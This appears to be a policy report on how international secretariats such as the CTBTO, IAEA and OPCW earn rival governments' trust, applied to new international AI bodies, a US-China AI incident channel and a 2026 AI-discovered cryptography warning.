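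On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, gave details that outsiders could check. He said that a CTBTO station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC, and he was confident that it was a single explosion, not an earthquake or mining (Hudson Institute, *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty*, 2026). Floyd then issued a second statement, which said that the network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, and that it was "not possible to assess the cause" with confidence from this data alone (Floyd (2026)).

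The two replies are compatible, but the second was far more informative, and the CTBTO gave it only after Washington had published the time. When a reporter asked about the second statement on 25 February, the Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning repeated that the accusation was groundless and did not mention the CTBTO (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026). Yeaw mocked the CTBTO, saying it "came late to the party" in admitting its limits.

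Kitov found that the Reviewed Event Bulletin was no help because it listed only one event in the region that day, at 10:38, more than an hour after the supposed test. The bulletin misses many real events there below about magnitude 4. Kitov searched three days of recordings for signals resembling those of past events and found 30 candidates, which analysts would still need to check. Most occurred during the day and in places with a history of such events, so mining and other industry probably caused many of them.

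Independent specialists could not settle the matter either. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a small signal at 09:18 with features that can be consistent with an explosion. But an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it, and Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that NORSAR could not "confirm or refute" the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no signs of a test at China's test site on that date.

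Rombach takes the accusation more seriously. He interprets the two signals as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity, and notes that the State Department put the apparent yield at 10 tonnes. Decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so the real yield would have been 200 to 400 tonnes, which he thinks points to a nuclear explosion. This reasoning is partly circular, since the larger figure is correct only if China used a cavity to hide the explosion. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) points out that the CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart and more than 100 kilometres from the test site. These coordinates don't support Rombach's explanation, though locations for such faint signals are too uncertain to rule it out.

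A visit to the site might have helped, because gas from an explosion can seep out through cracks in the rock. The treaty allows such inspections only once it is in force, so for now the CTBTO can only rehearse them. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising in Namibia. The United States and China are among the nine states whose failure to ratify prevents a real inspection. According to an Associated Press report in the Star Tribune, Yeaw also accused China of refusing to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site.

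### Describing damage at Zaporizhzhia

The IAEA also avoids assigning blame for attacks on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, but its members don't get raw data to study for themselves. Russian forces seized the plant in March 2022. That September, Grossi led a team of inspectors there, and some stayed to start a permanent IAEA presence. His first report described damage from shelling and called for a protection zone around the plant, but it did not say who had fired the shells.

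Both governments were dissatisfied. Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, regretted that the report had not named the source of the shelling, which Russia blamed on Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky had complained a few days earlier that the IAEA had not called on Russia to demilitarise the plant. When drones hit the site in April 2024, Russia blamed Ukraine, which accused Russia of staging the attack. The inspectors confirmed the damage but again did not say who was responsible. They also could not establish the cause of a cooling tower fire that August.

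The IAEA has good reasons for this restraint, since its inspectors see only what Russia lets them see and need both armies to let them travel safely. But a plain description can still implicate one side. In July 2023 the inspectors reported mines between the plant's inner and outer fences, and because Russia controlled the site, readers could infer that the mines were Russian. When the reported facts did not indicate who was responsible, outside governments had two opposing accusations and little new evidence for choosing between them.

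### Who reads the data

Withholding a verdict seems to have helped the CTBTO keep Russia's cooperation. Russia finished installing its last station in August 2023, a few months before it withdrew its ratification, and its experts took part in the Namibian exercise, even though its relations with the OPCW had by then become openly hostile. But the CTBTO has never had to tell its members about a large explosion that Russia denied, so nobody knows whether Russia would keep cooperating after such a report.

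Leaving the judgement to governments also favours those with plenty of seismologists, such as the United States and China. A small state without any can download the recordings from Makanchi but must rely on someone else to explain them, and it may trust the US State Department less than it trusts the secretariat in Vienna. Foundations such as NORSAR can provide some of this help, but they depend on evidence that many countries can record at once, which may not exist for an emergency inside an AI company.

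The rule also did not keep the CTBTO out of the dispute over China. Journalists wanted an answer, and Floyd's first reply sounded enough like a verdict for China to use it as one. The CTBTO could have avoided much of this without judging anybody if it had published at the start what it had recorded that day and how large a hidden explosion it might have missed.

On 23 February Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament that the technology exists to make the network more sensitive, "albeit at a cost" (Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*). Six months later, according to Rombach, the United States still had not paid its contribution for the year.

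## The new international AI bodies and who distrusts them

No international secretariat has the power to issue emergency alerts about AI. Among the newer international AI bodies, a UN panel of scientists writes an annual report, a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai offers training and cooperation, and a team hosted by the British government summarises research on AI safety. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel, has not joined the Shanghai organisation and declined to endorse the British-hosted team's latest report. In December 2026 two American companies announced weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and other governments had to decide for themselves whether to believe the companies.

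### The UN's panel of scientists

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, the idea came from advisers whom Secretary-General António Guterres had convened in 2023. Guterres picked the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The UN's telecommunications agency, its digital technology office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates first, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The members come from 37 countries and serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

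On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States had insisted on a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the US representative calling the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". American diplomats also complained that the selection was not transparent and that such bodies "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes".

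The membership gives little reason to fear authoritarian influence. China has two members, and Russia and Iran have one each, while nearly half of the 40 come from the United States and its allies. But a government that does not want the UN to assess AI at all would object whoever the members were.

Ukraine abstained over a narrower complaint about one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation. It said he had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine still supported the Panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it.

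Britain urged the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The OPCW could have benefited from such rules before its inspectors disagreed over Douma.

The Panel synthesises existing research in an annual report. The Assembly scheduled the first report for a UN dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026. Published research is a poor source of early warnings, because an emergency inside an AI company would probably be over, or out of control, before anyone wrote a paper about it. The Secretary-General could use Article 99 of the Charter to bring an AI emergency to the Security Council, but would need evidence from a source other than the Panel.

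### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists 29 founding states. Eight more joined soon afterwards, including Iran and Vietnam, which signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

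WAICO's 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. It does not include the United States, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea or any European Union country. Guterres attended the signing, but WAICO is not part of the UN.

SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Any state may join. Its priorities are to train people in developing countries, match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and support the UN's work on AI, but not to issue alerts. WAICO had not settled its leadership and governance when SESEC described it, and SESEC does not explain how the Council will vote or who will pay. Those rules matter more to a rival than the agreement's description of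 WAICO as "independent". For example, if the Council worked by consensus, China could block any statement about a Chinese company.

Caixin Global reports that at WAICO's launch President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. He also promised to deploy "Mazu", a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather, in 30 countries. Poorer states therefore have good reasons to join WAICO whatever they think of Beijing's impartiality, so their membership is weak evidence that they would believe an alert from Shanghai. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralist or will spread Chinese-led standards.

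### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the other two bodies. Governments commissioned it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and its first full edition came out in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it and has the final say over its contents. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the secretariat belongs to the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government.

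*Time* reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, though it had supported the first. Bengio told the magazine that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. Britain, China and the European Union were among the edition's backers.

Influential Chinese researchers have used the report even though its secretariat is British. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article, describes a May 2026 essay by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with long-standing ties to Chinese intelligence. The essay cites the report as evidence that AI is advancing rapidly and that managing its risks has become a global issue. This point is easy to accept because China was already arguing for international cooperation. A finding that a particular Chinese model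 was dangerous would be a much harder test of Beijing's trust.

Such a finding would also draw attention to the secretariat's host, the AI Security Institute. The institute tests unreleased models for American companies under confidential agreements, so Chinese officials could suspect the secretariat of passing on American information, as Iraqi officials did with UNSCOM. Bengio's opinions might trouble Washington more. In 2023 he signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and governments that want to build AI faster may discount an alarm from him because they expect him to raise one.

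Bengio's team can publish more often than once a year, and it issued two short updates in late 2025. But it has no right to demand information from companies or governments, and it cannot declare an emergency.

### Washington and Beijing talk directly

The United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The dialogue would let each government warn the other without going through a secretariat. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He expected talks within four to eight weeks.

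Two months after the visit, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) still discussed who should attend the first meeting. It recommends regular exchanges between technical experts, in which neither side demands concessions. At the last such talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade and politics.

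Neither country had a dedicated channel for reporting AI incidents to the other when the dialogue was announced. In Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, two researchers recommend creating one, partly because the existing lines have a poor record:

| Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|
| American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered |
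| Collision of Chinese and American military aircraft near Hainan, 2001 | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
| Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | China left the defence telephone line dormant and cancelled other military talks |
| Chinese balloon over the United States, 2023 | China left the defence line dormant |

After the Belgrade bombing, Jiang Zemin did not take President Bill Clinton's call for a week. The defence line is slow even when both sides want to use it, because a call requires 48 hours' notice.

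In all four crises, China had a grievance or something to explain, and not answering was a way to show anger or gain time. It might also not answer an American call about a Chinese AI system. The caller would learn very little from the silence, which could mean that China was guilty, angry or still trying to find out what had happened. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, warns that a malfunctioning AI system could be misread as a deliberate attack.

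Karson and Koh suggest that civilian agencies should run the new channel and use it for routine messages so it does not sit idle between emergencies. It would carry technical facts and leave out attribution, much as the CTBTO does. But the CTBTO's members receive recordings from stations in many countries, whereas each government on a two-way line would hear only what its rival chose to tell it. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, supports exchanging incident reports but says China would refuse to be "folded passively" into rules Washington had written.

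### A warning about the internet's cryptography

Websites, banks and armies protect their messages with cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. On 2 December 2026, three American security agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, also urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods use different mathematics and should resist quantum computers.

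Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves three days later. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Washington had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use.

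No international secretariat had the job of checking any of this. The Chinese and Russian governments had to rely on two American companies, the US government and a close US ally.

### Did a rival have reason to believe it?

The best evidence for the warning was that the companies were bringing forward the switch of their own systems "from several years out to the first half of 2027". This is expensive and disruptive, which made their statement more credible.

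Suppose a rival government initially put the chance that the companies had found a serious weakness at 10%. It thinks they would announce a real one 80% of the time, and would make the same announcement 20% of the time if they had found nothing serious, perhaps for publicity. The announcement alone should then raise its estimate to about 31%. Now suppose the companies also rush to replace their own cryptography. If the government thinks they would do both 80% of the time after a real discovery but only 2% of the time otherwise, its estimate should rise to about 82%. Foreign governments will be able to check much of this replacement themselves in 2027, because anyone who connects to a website can see what cryptography its server offers.

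The warning also accused no state. A weakness in widely used mathematics exposes American secrets too, and China had already taken the companies' abilities seriously. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

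But a rival could not check the mathematics. Days earlier Anthropic had published separate results on a kind of post-quantum cryptography, with proofs that any competent mathematician could examine. The companies had good reason to be more secretive this time, because a full explanation would have helped attackers. They could have proved that they had found something by publishing the solution to a test problem that nobody could otherwise solve, but this would have revealed which system was weak, and it would have worked only if the attack was already practical.

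Britain's confirmation should have persuaded Canada more than China. British government cryptographers are among the best in the world and invented a form of public-key cryptography before academics did, so they would be unlikely to endorse a mistake. But Britain and the United States share intelligence so closely that a suspicious government would count them as almost one source.

Foreign governments also have a precedent for suspecting the NSA when it tells people which cryptography to use. In 2006 the US standards agency approved a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built a secret way into it, and the standards agency dropped the method. The precedent gives less reason to suspect the new post-quantum standards, because researchers from many countries designed the candidates and tried to break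 them in an open competition.

A government that fully believed the warning might have trusted Washington even less afterwards. American officials knew about the weaknesses before anyone else outside the companies and helped decide when the public would find out. Intelligence agencies store encrypted messages to read later if they can, so a head start of even a few months could be valuable. The companies did not disclose how long the head start was. China also lacked inside access to the models. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and that no Chinese institution was in the group that Anthropic allowed to use it to find flaws in their own systems.

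### Reactions in China and Russia

In *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported the NSA's warning and the companies' joint statement without disputing either.

In *今日视点丨针对近期AI进展对加密技术的可能影响，美政企两界密集发声*, published in *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper run by China's science ministry, Hu (2026) noticed that the American agencies wrote of "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural, and concluded that there must be more behind the warning than Anthropic's published papers. For support, Hu cited people outside the US government. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of cryptography, was affected. The Israeli cryptographer Yehuda Lindell thought the agencies' wording pointed to a weakness that nobody could exploit yet. The *Financial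 Times* reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA.

*OpenAI、Anthropic又共同发声了，互联网即将暴露一大批风险？* (2026), from the commercial Chinese site 凤凰网科技, similarly treated the effect on systems in use as confirmed and only the algorithms and the severity as uncertain.

These are news reports and commentary, not government decisions, but their tone differs sharply from that of China's replies to warnings about China. In September Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by complaining of "fearmongering". In October, according to Xinhua, his colleague Mao Ning answered American hacking accusations by condemning false information spread for political purposes and asking for talks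 as equals. The same American senders were received better in December, when they warned China about a danger without blaming China for it.

The Russian response was more divided. SecurityLab, a Russian cybersecurity site, reported the NSA's warning without comment. Vesti, on Russian state television's website, quoted the technology analyst Eldar Murtazin, who thought a break was unlikely. He said American agencies were using the story to impose new standards that companies had been reluctant to adopt and that might contain back doors. He also said Russia's own cryptography was good.

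Murtazin's suspicion of the standards is a poor reason to dismiss the weakness, because a government can believe an alert and still reject the advice that comes with it, as many did with WHO's advice on travel. China began collecting proposals for its own post-quantum standards in 2025, so it could replace vulnerable cryptography without using anything the NSA had approved. The main Russian and Chinese standards for digital signatures also rely on elliptic curves, so the weakness could affect them too if Prince's advice was sound.

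## Staff and leaders: nationality, secondment and removal from office

UNSCOM borrowed its inspectors from governments, and a spying scandal helped end it. The OPCW employs its own inspectors, yet Russia rejects their findings. The CTBTO hires people on much the same terms as the OPCW, with a limit of about seven years for most professional staff, and Russia still works with it, so staffing rules don't explain why Russia treats the two bodies differently. But careless staffing can discredit a secretariat whose findings are accurate, as happened to UNSCOM in Iraq. If a secretariat's head needs governments' votes to stay in office, any accused state can also blame an unwelcome report on the head's dependence on those governments.

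### Who holds the posts

Western countries have kept a large share of the UN's top jobs. In 2007, people from Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand held 47% of the roughly 80 most senior posts in the UN Secretariat, although their countries had 12% of the world's population. The American share had fallen from over 30% in the UN's early years, but other Western countries gained most of what it lost. China held about 1% of these posts on average between 1947 and 2007.

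Sweden, with 0.1% of the world's people, has held over 4% of senior UN posts since 1950. Countries with many embassies generally get more of these posts. When a country's share of the world's embassies grew by one percentage point, its share of senior posts typically grew by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Governments therefore seem to win these posts partly through diplomatic effort. Neutral countries do not generally get more posts than others, so Sweden's neutrality probably does not explain its large share.

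Parizek and Stephen, in *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats*, found that the national make-up of the wider staff in 35 UN bodies moved closer to that of the world's population between 1997 and 2015. The shift came mainly at the expense of powerful states and was strongest in large, prominent organisations.

Emerging powers have gained unevenly. China's staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) rose from 43 to 99 between 2004 and 2015, while American staff fell from 477 to 366, as Parízek and Stephen report in *Emerging powers want more staff in international organisations*. India's share of UN staff rose from 2.1% to 2.7%, but the shares of almost all the other large emerging and Western economies fell. A Chinese official who complains that Westerners run international organisations is therefore exaggerating only slightly. The imbalance does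 not show that Western staff are biased, but it leaves China with fewer of its own people inside who could tell it whether they are.

Some governments also treat particular posts as their own. The General Assembly said in 1992 that, as a general rule, nobody should succeed a compatriot in a senior post. Yet all four heads of the UN's economic and social department between 2007 and 2024 were Chinese men, according to The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). Guéhenno belonged to a line of French heads of peacekeeping that began in 1997. Smaller states have also held posts in succession. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance over UN Senior Appointments* lists two successive Afghan heads of the UN mission in Kosovo. When a post is reserved, the Secretary-General chooses among candidates acceptable to one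 government, and a rival can reasonably suspect that the appointee will want to please that government.

### Do officials favour their own countries?

Officials who distribute money sometimes favour their own countries. In *Towards the Greater Good?* (2018), Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider studied the European Union's agriculture commissioners, who controlled the largest part of its budget. Having a national in the post raised a country's share of the whole EU budget by about one percentage point, or €850 million a year. Commissioners promise not to take instructions from any government, but this evidently did not make them impartial.

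Heads of UN agencies also seem to help their compatriots get jobs. Across 25 agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country's professional staff grew about 4% a year faster while one of its nationals was head or deputy head. At that rate, a country with 100 professionals in an agency would gain about 20 more in five years. The number of support staff, whom agencies mostly recruit locally, did not change. The extra growth began only after the appointment, which suggests that it wasn't just because these countries were already becoming more active. But home governments also gave the agencies more money, so agencies may have hired some of the new staff for new projects rather than through favouritism.

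Staff can easily skew budgets and jobs a little without anyone noticing. A laboratory result is harder to skew because people of several nationalities usually handle it. The evidence on favouritism therefore gives more reason to worry about who decides which sites to inspect or how to word an alert than about who runs the tests.

An official can also give in to a government without sharing its nationality. In 2021 outside investigators concluded that World Bank staff had altered data to benefit China in a ranking of business regulations. Tavadian recounts that Chinese officials had pressed the Bank's leaders about the ranking. One of those leaders was Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian who later became head of the IMF. According to the investigators, she asked her team to look for changes to the method that would keep China's score from falling. Georgieva disputed their findings, and the IMF's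 board kept her in office. Tavadian argues that she had no reason to fear Chinese retaliation against her personally. But the Bank was then asking its members, including China, for more capital, so the Bank itself had something to lose.

Representative staffing might make a secretariat more credible even if it didn't change the work. Parizek and Stephen attribute part of the shift in UN staffing to pressure on secretariats to look legitimate. This is evidence of what organisations expect from representative staffing, but not of whether it works. *Race, Representation, and the Legitimacy of International Organizations* proposes that a Black leader raises an organisation's legitimacy among Black citizens of any country, but has a weaker and possibly negative effect among white people. If so, the same appointment could raise trust in a secretariat among some audiences and lower it among others.

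### How governments keep a hold on staff

Tavadian compared the staff rules and codes of conduct of 35 international organisations. All of them required independence, and 31 required impartiality. The organisations allow very different practices despite making nearly identical promises.

A government's most direct hold over international staff is secondment, in which it lends an official to an international body and keeps employing or paying that person. Secondment is common at NATO and the European Commission. Tavadian points out that a body that depends on seconded staff may be unable to refuse them without losing an essential part of its workforce.

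A seconded official who breaks with his government can lose his UN post. In 1983 Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official seconded to the UN, asked for asylum in the United States and resigned from the Soviet service. His UN supervisors wanted to keep him, but the UN let his contract run out. The UN's staff tribunal upheld this decision, reasoning that no one could extend a secondment without the consent of the official's government. In 1987 the International Court of Justice found no legal error that justified overturning the ruling.

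Other Soviet officials caused the opposite problem. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet Under-Secretary-General who defected in 1978, said that half of the Soviet nationals working for the UN in New York and Geneva were intelligence officers or did intelligence work. A US Senate committee later put the share of intelligence officers at about a quarter. Neither source was neutral, since the committee was American and Shevchenko had secretly worked for the CIA. But Brian Urquhart, a British Under-Secretary-General, recalled that senior Soviet staff competed to be first to pass his office's papers to their delegation.

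Tavadian classes spying as disloyalty rather than a lack of independence, because spies often do their official jobs well and steal unrelated secrets. This distinction is less reassuring for a body that issues alerts, because the secrets worth stealing are central to its work. An accused state could learn from a leak which site inspectors will visit next. Leaks can also make states less willing to provide evidence. After a German court jailed a NATO employee in 2013 for selling secrets to Russia, some NATO members became reluctant to share sensitive information with the organisation.

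Lending staff also favours governments that can afford it. In the 1990s, countries, most of them rich, lent the UN's peacekeeping department more than a hundred military officers free of charge. Developing countries objected that this gave the lenders too much influence, and the General Assembly had most of the officers replaced by 1999.

A government can also top up the pay of its nationals. The UN's *Standards of conduct* tell staff to refuse any payment connected with their UN job and ask governments not to offer one. During the Cold War, the Soviet government instead took part of its nationals' UN salaries. Top-ups are easy to hide, so it is hard to know how common they are now.

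Technical bodies normally use short contracts, and the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO offer few people a lifelong career. AAFI-AFICS, an association of former international officials, quotes a passage that describes the ideal service as a "cadre of permanent officials recruited on the basis of merit" but calls this ideal unattainable. Short contracts bring in up-to-date specialists and let nationals of more countries serve. But an inspector with two years left may soon need another job, and the most likely employer for a specialist in nerve agents is a government.

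Moving staff between countries may help keep them impartial. Tavadian cites a study of two UN humanitarian agencies, which found that people who worked outside their own country came to identify less with it. Locally recruited staff were more exposed to pressure from the host government, even when their work was clerical.

### Governments that vet the staff

Some governments insist on approving secretariat staff before they start work. In the early 1950s the UN's first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, dismissed Americans whom their government suspected of communist sympathies. Tavadian calls this a fundamental mistake that invited other governments to interfere. From 1953 the United States investigated the loyalty of Americans who wanted UN jobs, and stopped only after a federal court ruled against the practice in 1986.

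Today, such interference is most common in countries that host peace operations. Host governments refuse visas or formal approval to officials who have criticised them or who come from an unfriendly state. Secretariats often settle these cases privately to avoid embarrassing the host, so other members never hear about them. Tavadian would require the head of the secretariat to report every attempt to the governing board.

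Vetting is more dangerous when the government doing it is also under inspection. Clark, Dolan and Hanson (2025), in *Individuals in Institutions*, studied how the World Bank and the IMF assigned 3,643 project leaders and 431 country representatives. Staff with Western nationalities and elite degrees tended to go to richer and more powerful countries. Clark and colleagues explain this as a way to win cooperation, because governments that want a loan prefer an official who seems influential. They add that a country under monitoring may want a worse official who ignores cheating or cannot spot it.

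States may reject individual IAEA inspectors under their safeguards agreements, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones assigned to it. This right gives an accused state some protection against spies, but it also lets the state remove the inspectors most likely to find violations. A secretariat would be better protected if states had to give public reasons for each refusal.

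### The case for loaned experts

Tavadian would ban secondment and any right to return to a government job afterwards. A secretariat would then lose people it cannot easily replace, because most weapons experts work for governments and few would give up their careers for a seven-year contract.

Staff also know things about their own countries that outsiders miss. Roberts (2025), in *Geographic Representation and Information Capacity in International Organizations*, found that when the European Commission's economics department employed more people from a member state, its forecasts for that state became more accurate. This is a good argument for hiring from many countries, but not necessarily for secondment, because permanent staff also know their home countries.

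A better argument for seconding staff is that a rival may believe evidence that its own people have examined. Argentina and Brazil, which both once had secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. Inspectors from each country check the other's sites, and most of them work for their own country's nuclear institutions between missions. Nobody expects them to be independent of their governments. Each side trusts the system because its own experts take part. It helped that both governments had already decided to end their rivalry, and that the IAEA inspects the same sites.

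Secondment does not guarantee a state's support. Russia lent staff to UNSCOM but still wanted it abolished. Loaned experts may also leak inspection plans, as UNSCOM officials suspected some Russians of doing. A secretariat could reduce that risk by showing loaned experts the evidence after an inspection but not the plans for the next one. Permanent staff would still decide whether to issue an alert.

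Such experts could even make an alert about their own country more persuasive. Suppose a third government thinks an alert about China is as likely to be true as false. It also believes that a Chinese expert on loan would endorse a true alert only 30% of the time, because of pressure from home, and a false one 2% of the time. An endorsement should then raise its belief in the alert to about 94%, while a refusal should lower it only to about 42%, because the expert would probably refuse either way. But this works only if the expert is free to endorse the alert, and Yakimetz's experience suggests that a secretariat would have to offer a permanent job to anyone who did.

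### Choosing and removing the head

Most heads of these organisations can seek at least one more term:

| Head | Length of term | Reappointment |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | 5 years | No formal limit, but nobody has served more than two full terms |
| WHO Director-General | 5 years | Once |
| IAEA Director General | 4 years | No formal limit; ElBaradei and Amano each won three terms |
| OPCW Director-General | 4 years | Once |
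| CTBTO Executive Secretary | 4 years | Nobody has served more than two terms |

Denying a leader a second term can be much easier than dismissing one. It took 48 governments to dismiss Bustani from the OPCW, but a single permanent member of the Security Council can block a Secretary-General's reappointment. In April 1996 Israeli shells killed about 100 civilians sheltering at a UN base in Qana, Lebanon. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali published the finding of a UN investigation that gross errors were unlikely to have caused the shelling. This displeased the United States, Israel's ally. That November it vetoed his second term, though the Council's other 14 members supported him. The United States had other complaints about him, such as slow reform, so nobody can say how much the report mattered. Later Secretaries-General could still conclude from the veto that publishing such a finding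 is risky.

At WHO, a head who wanted another term can be roughly compared with one who did not. Brundtland had announced in August 2002 that she would not stand again, so she did not need members' votes when she criticised China over SARS the next year. Tedros, who praised China in January 2020, could still hope for reappointment in 2022. But he proposed the laboratory audits in Wuhan only ten months before that vote, when he had more reason to be careful. China also has no veto at WHO, where all the members elect the Director-General. The prospect of reappointment may have influenced Tedros, but it does not explain his conduct very well.

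A single, non-renewable term would remove this incentive. Before the UN chose a new Secretary-General in 2016, campaigners asked for a single seven-year term, but the General Assembly did not adopt the idea. The change would not have stopped candidates from making promises to get the job, like the one in the Amano cable. It might even have led to more of them, because governments would choose someone new every seven years rather than every ten, the normal interval if heads serve two five-year terms.

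The prospect of another job can also still influence a head who is limited to a single term. Grossi's candidacy for Secretary-General would have raised the same suspicions even if he had been barred from another term at the IAEA. An organisation could forbid its head to run for another international post while in office and for a few years afterwards. This would put off some ambitious candidates, who are often good at the job.

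A head limited to a single term needs stronger protection against dismissal, because members who cannot refuse the head a second term have more reason to dismiss. The rules could require stated grounds, a hearing, and a majority of all members rather than of those voting for or against. The last requirement alone would have kept Bustani in office, because only 48 of the OPCW's about 145 members voted to remove him.

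## Members, votes and money

Voting rules affect how easily member governments can dismiss a secretariat's head, block a finding or turn it into a dispute between alliances. Governments also have power over a secretariat because they fund it. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause the destruction of chemical weapons in Syria.

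### Who votes on what

In the full assemblies of WHO, the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO, every member has one vote, however much it pays. Their governing boards are less alike:

| Body | Governing board | Majority for important decisions | Who issues the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 34 members from six regions | Two-thirds of those voting | The Director-General |
| IAEA | 35 members: 13 with advanced nuclear technology and 22 that the full membership elects | More than half of those voting, or two-thirds on the budget | The Director General reports findings, and the Board decides whether they amount to non-compliance |
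| OPCW | 41 members from five regions, some with large chemical industries | Two-thirds of all board members | The staff, who in Syria also name the perpetrator |
| CTBTO | None until the treaty takes effect, then 51 members from six regions | For now, consensus of all signatories if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those voting | The staff send out data without a verdict |

Seats on WHO's board reflect the number of countries in a region more than its population. Europe has eight seats and South-East Asia, the region that includes India, has three, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026). The imbalance has little effect on alerts, because the board does not vote on them.

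The size of the required majority can change the result even when the inspectors' evidence is the same. If the IAEA needed two-thirds of all board members, as the OPCW does, a resolution would take 24 votes. The Board would then have failed to find Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and would have fallen one vote short of reporting Iran to the Security Council in September 2026.

Voting rules also determine what happens when neither side can assemble a majority. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a surprise inspection of another member, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the nuclear-test-ban treaty, an inspection will need 30 yes votes out of 51, so an accused state could escape one if 22 members voted no, abstained or stayed away. An organisation could protect its alerts with a rule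 like the Convention's, by letting staff issue them unless a large majority objected. But a favourable rule does not ensure that states will use it. No state demanded a surprise chemical inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

### How a vote can discredit a finding

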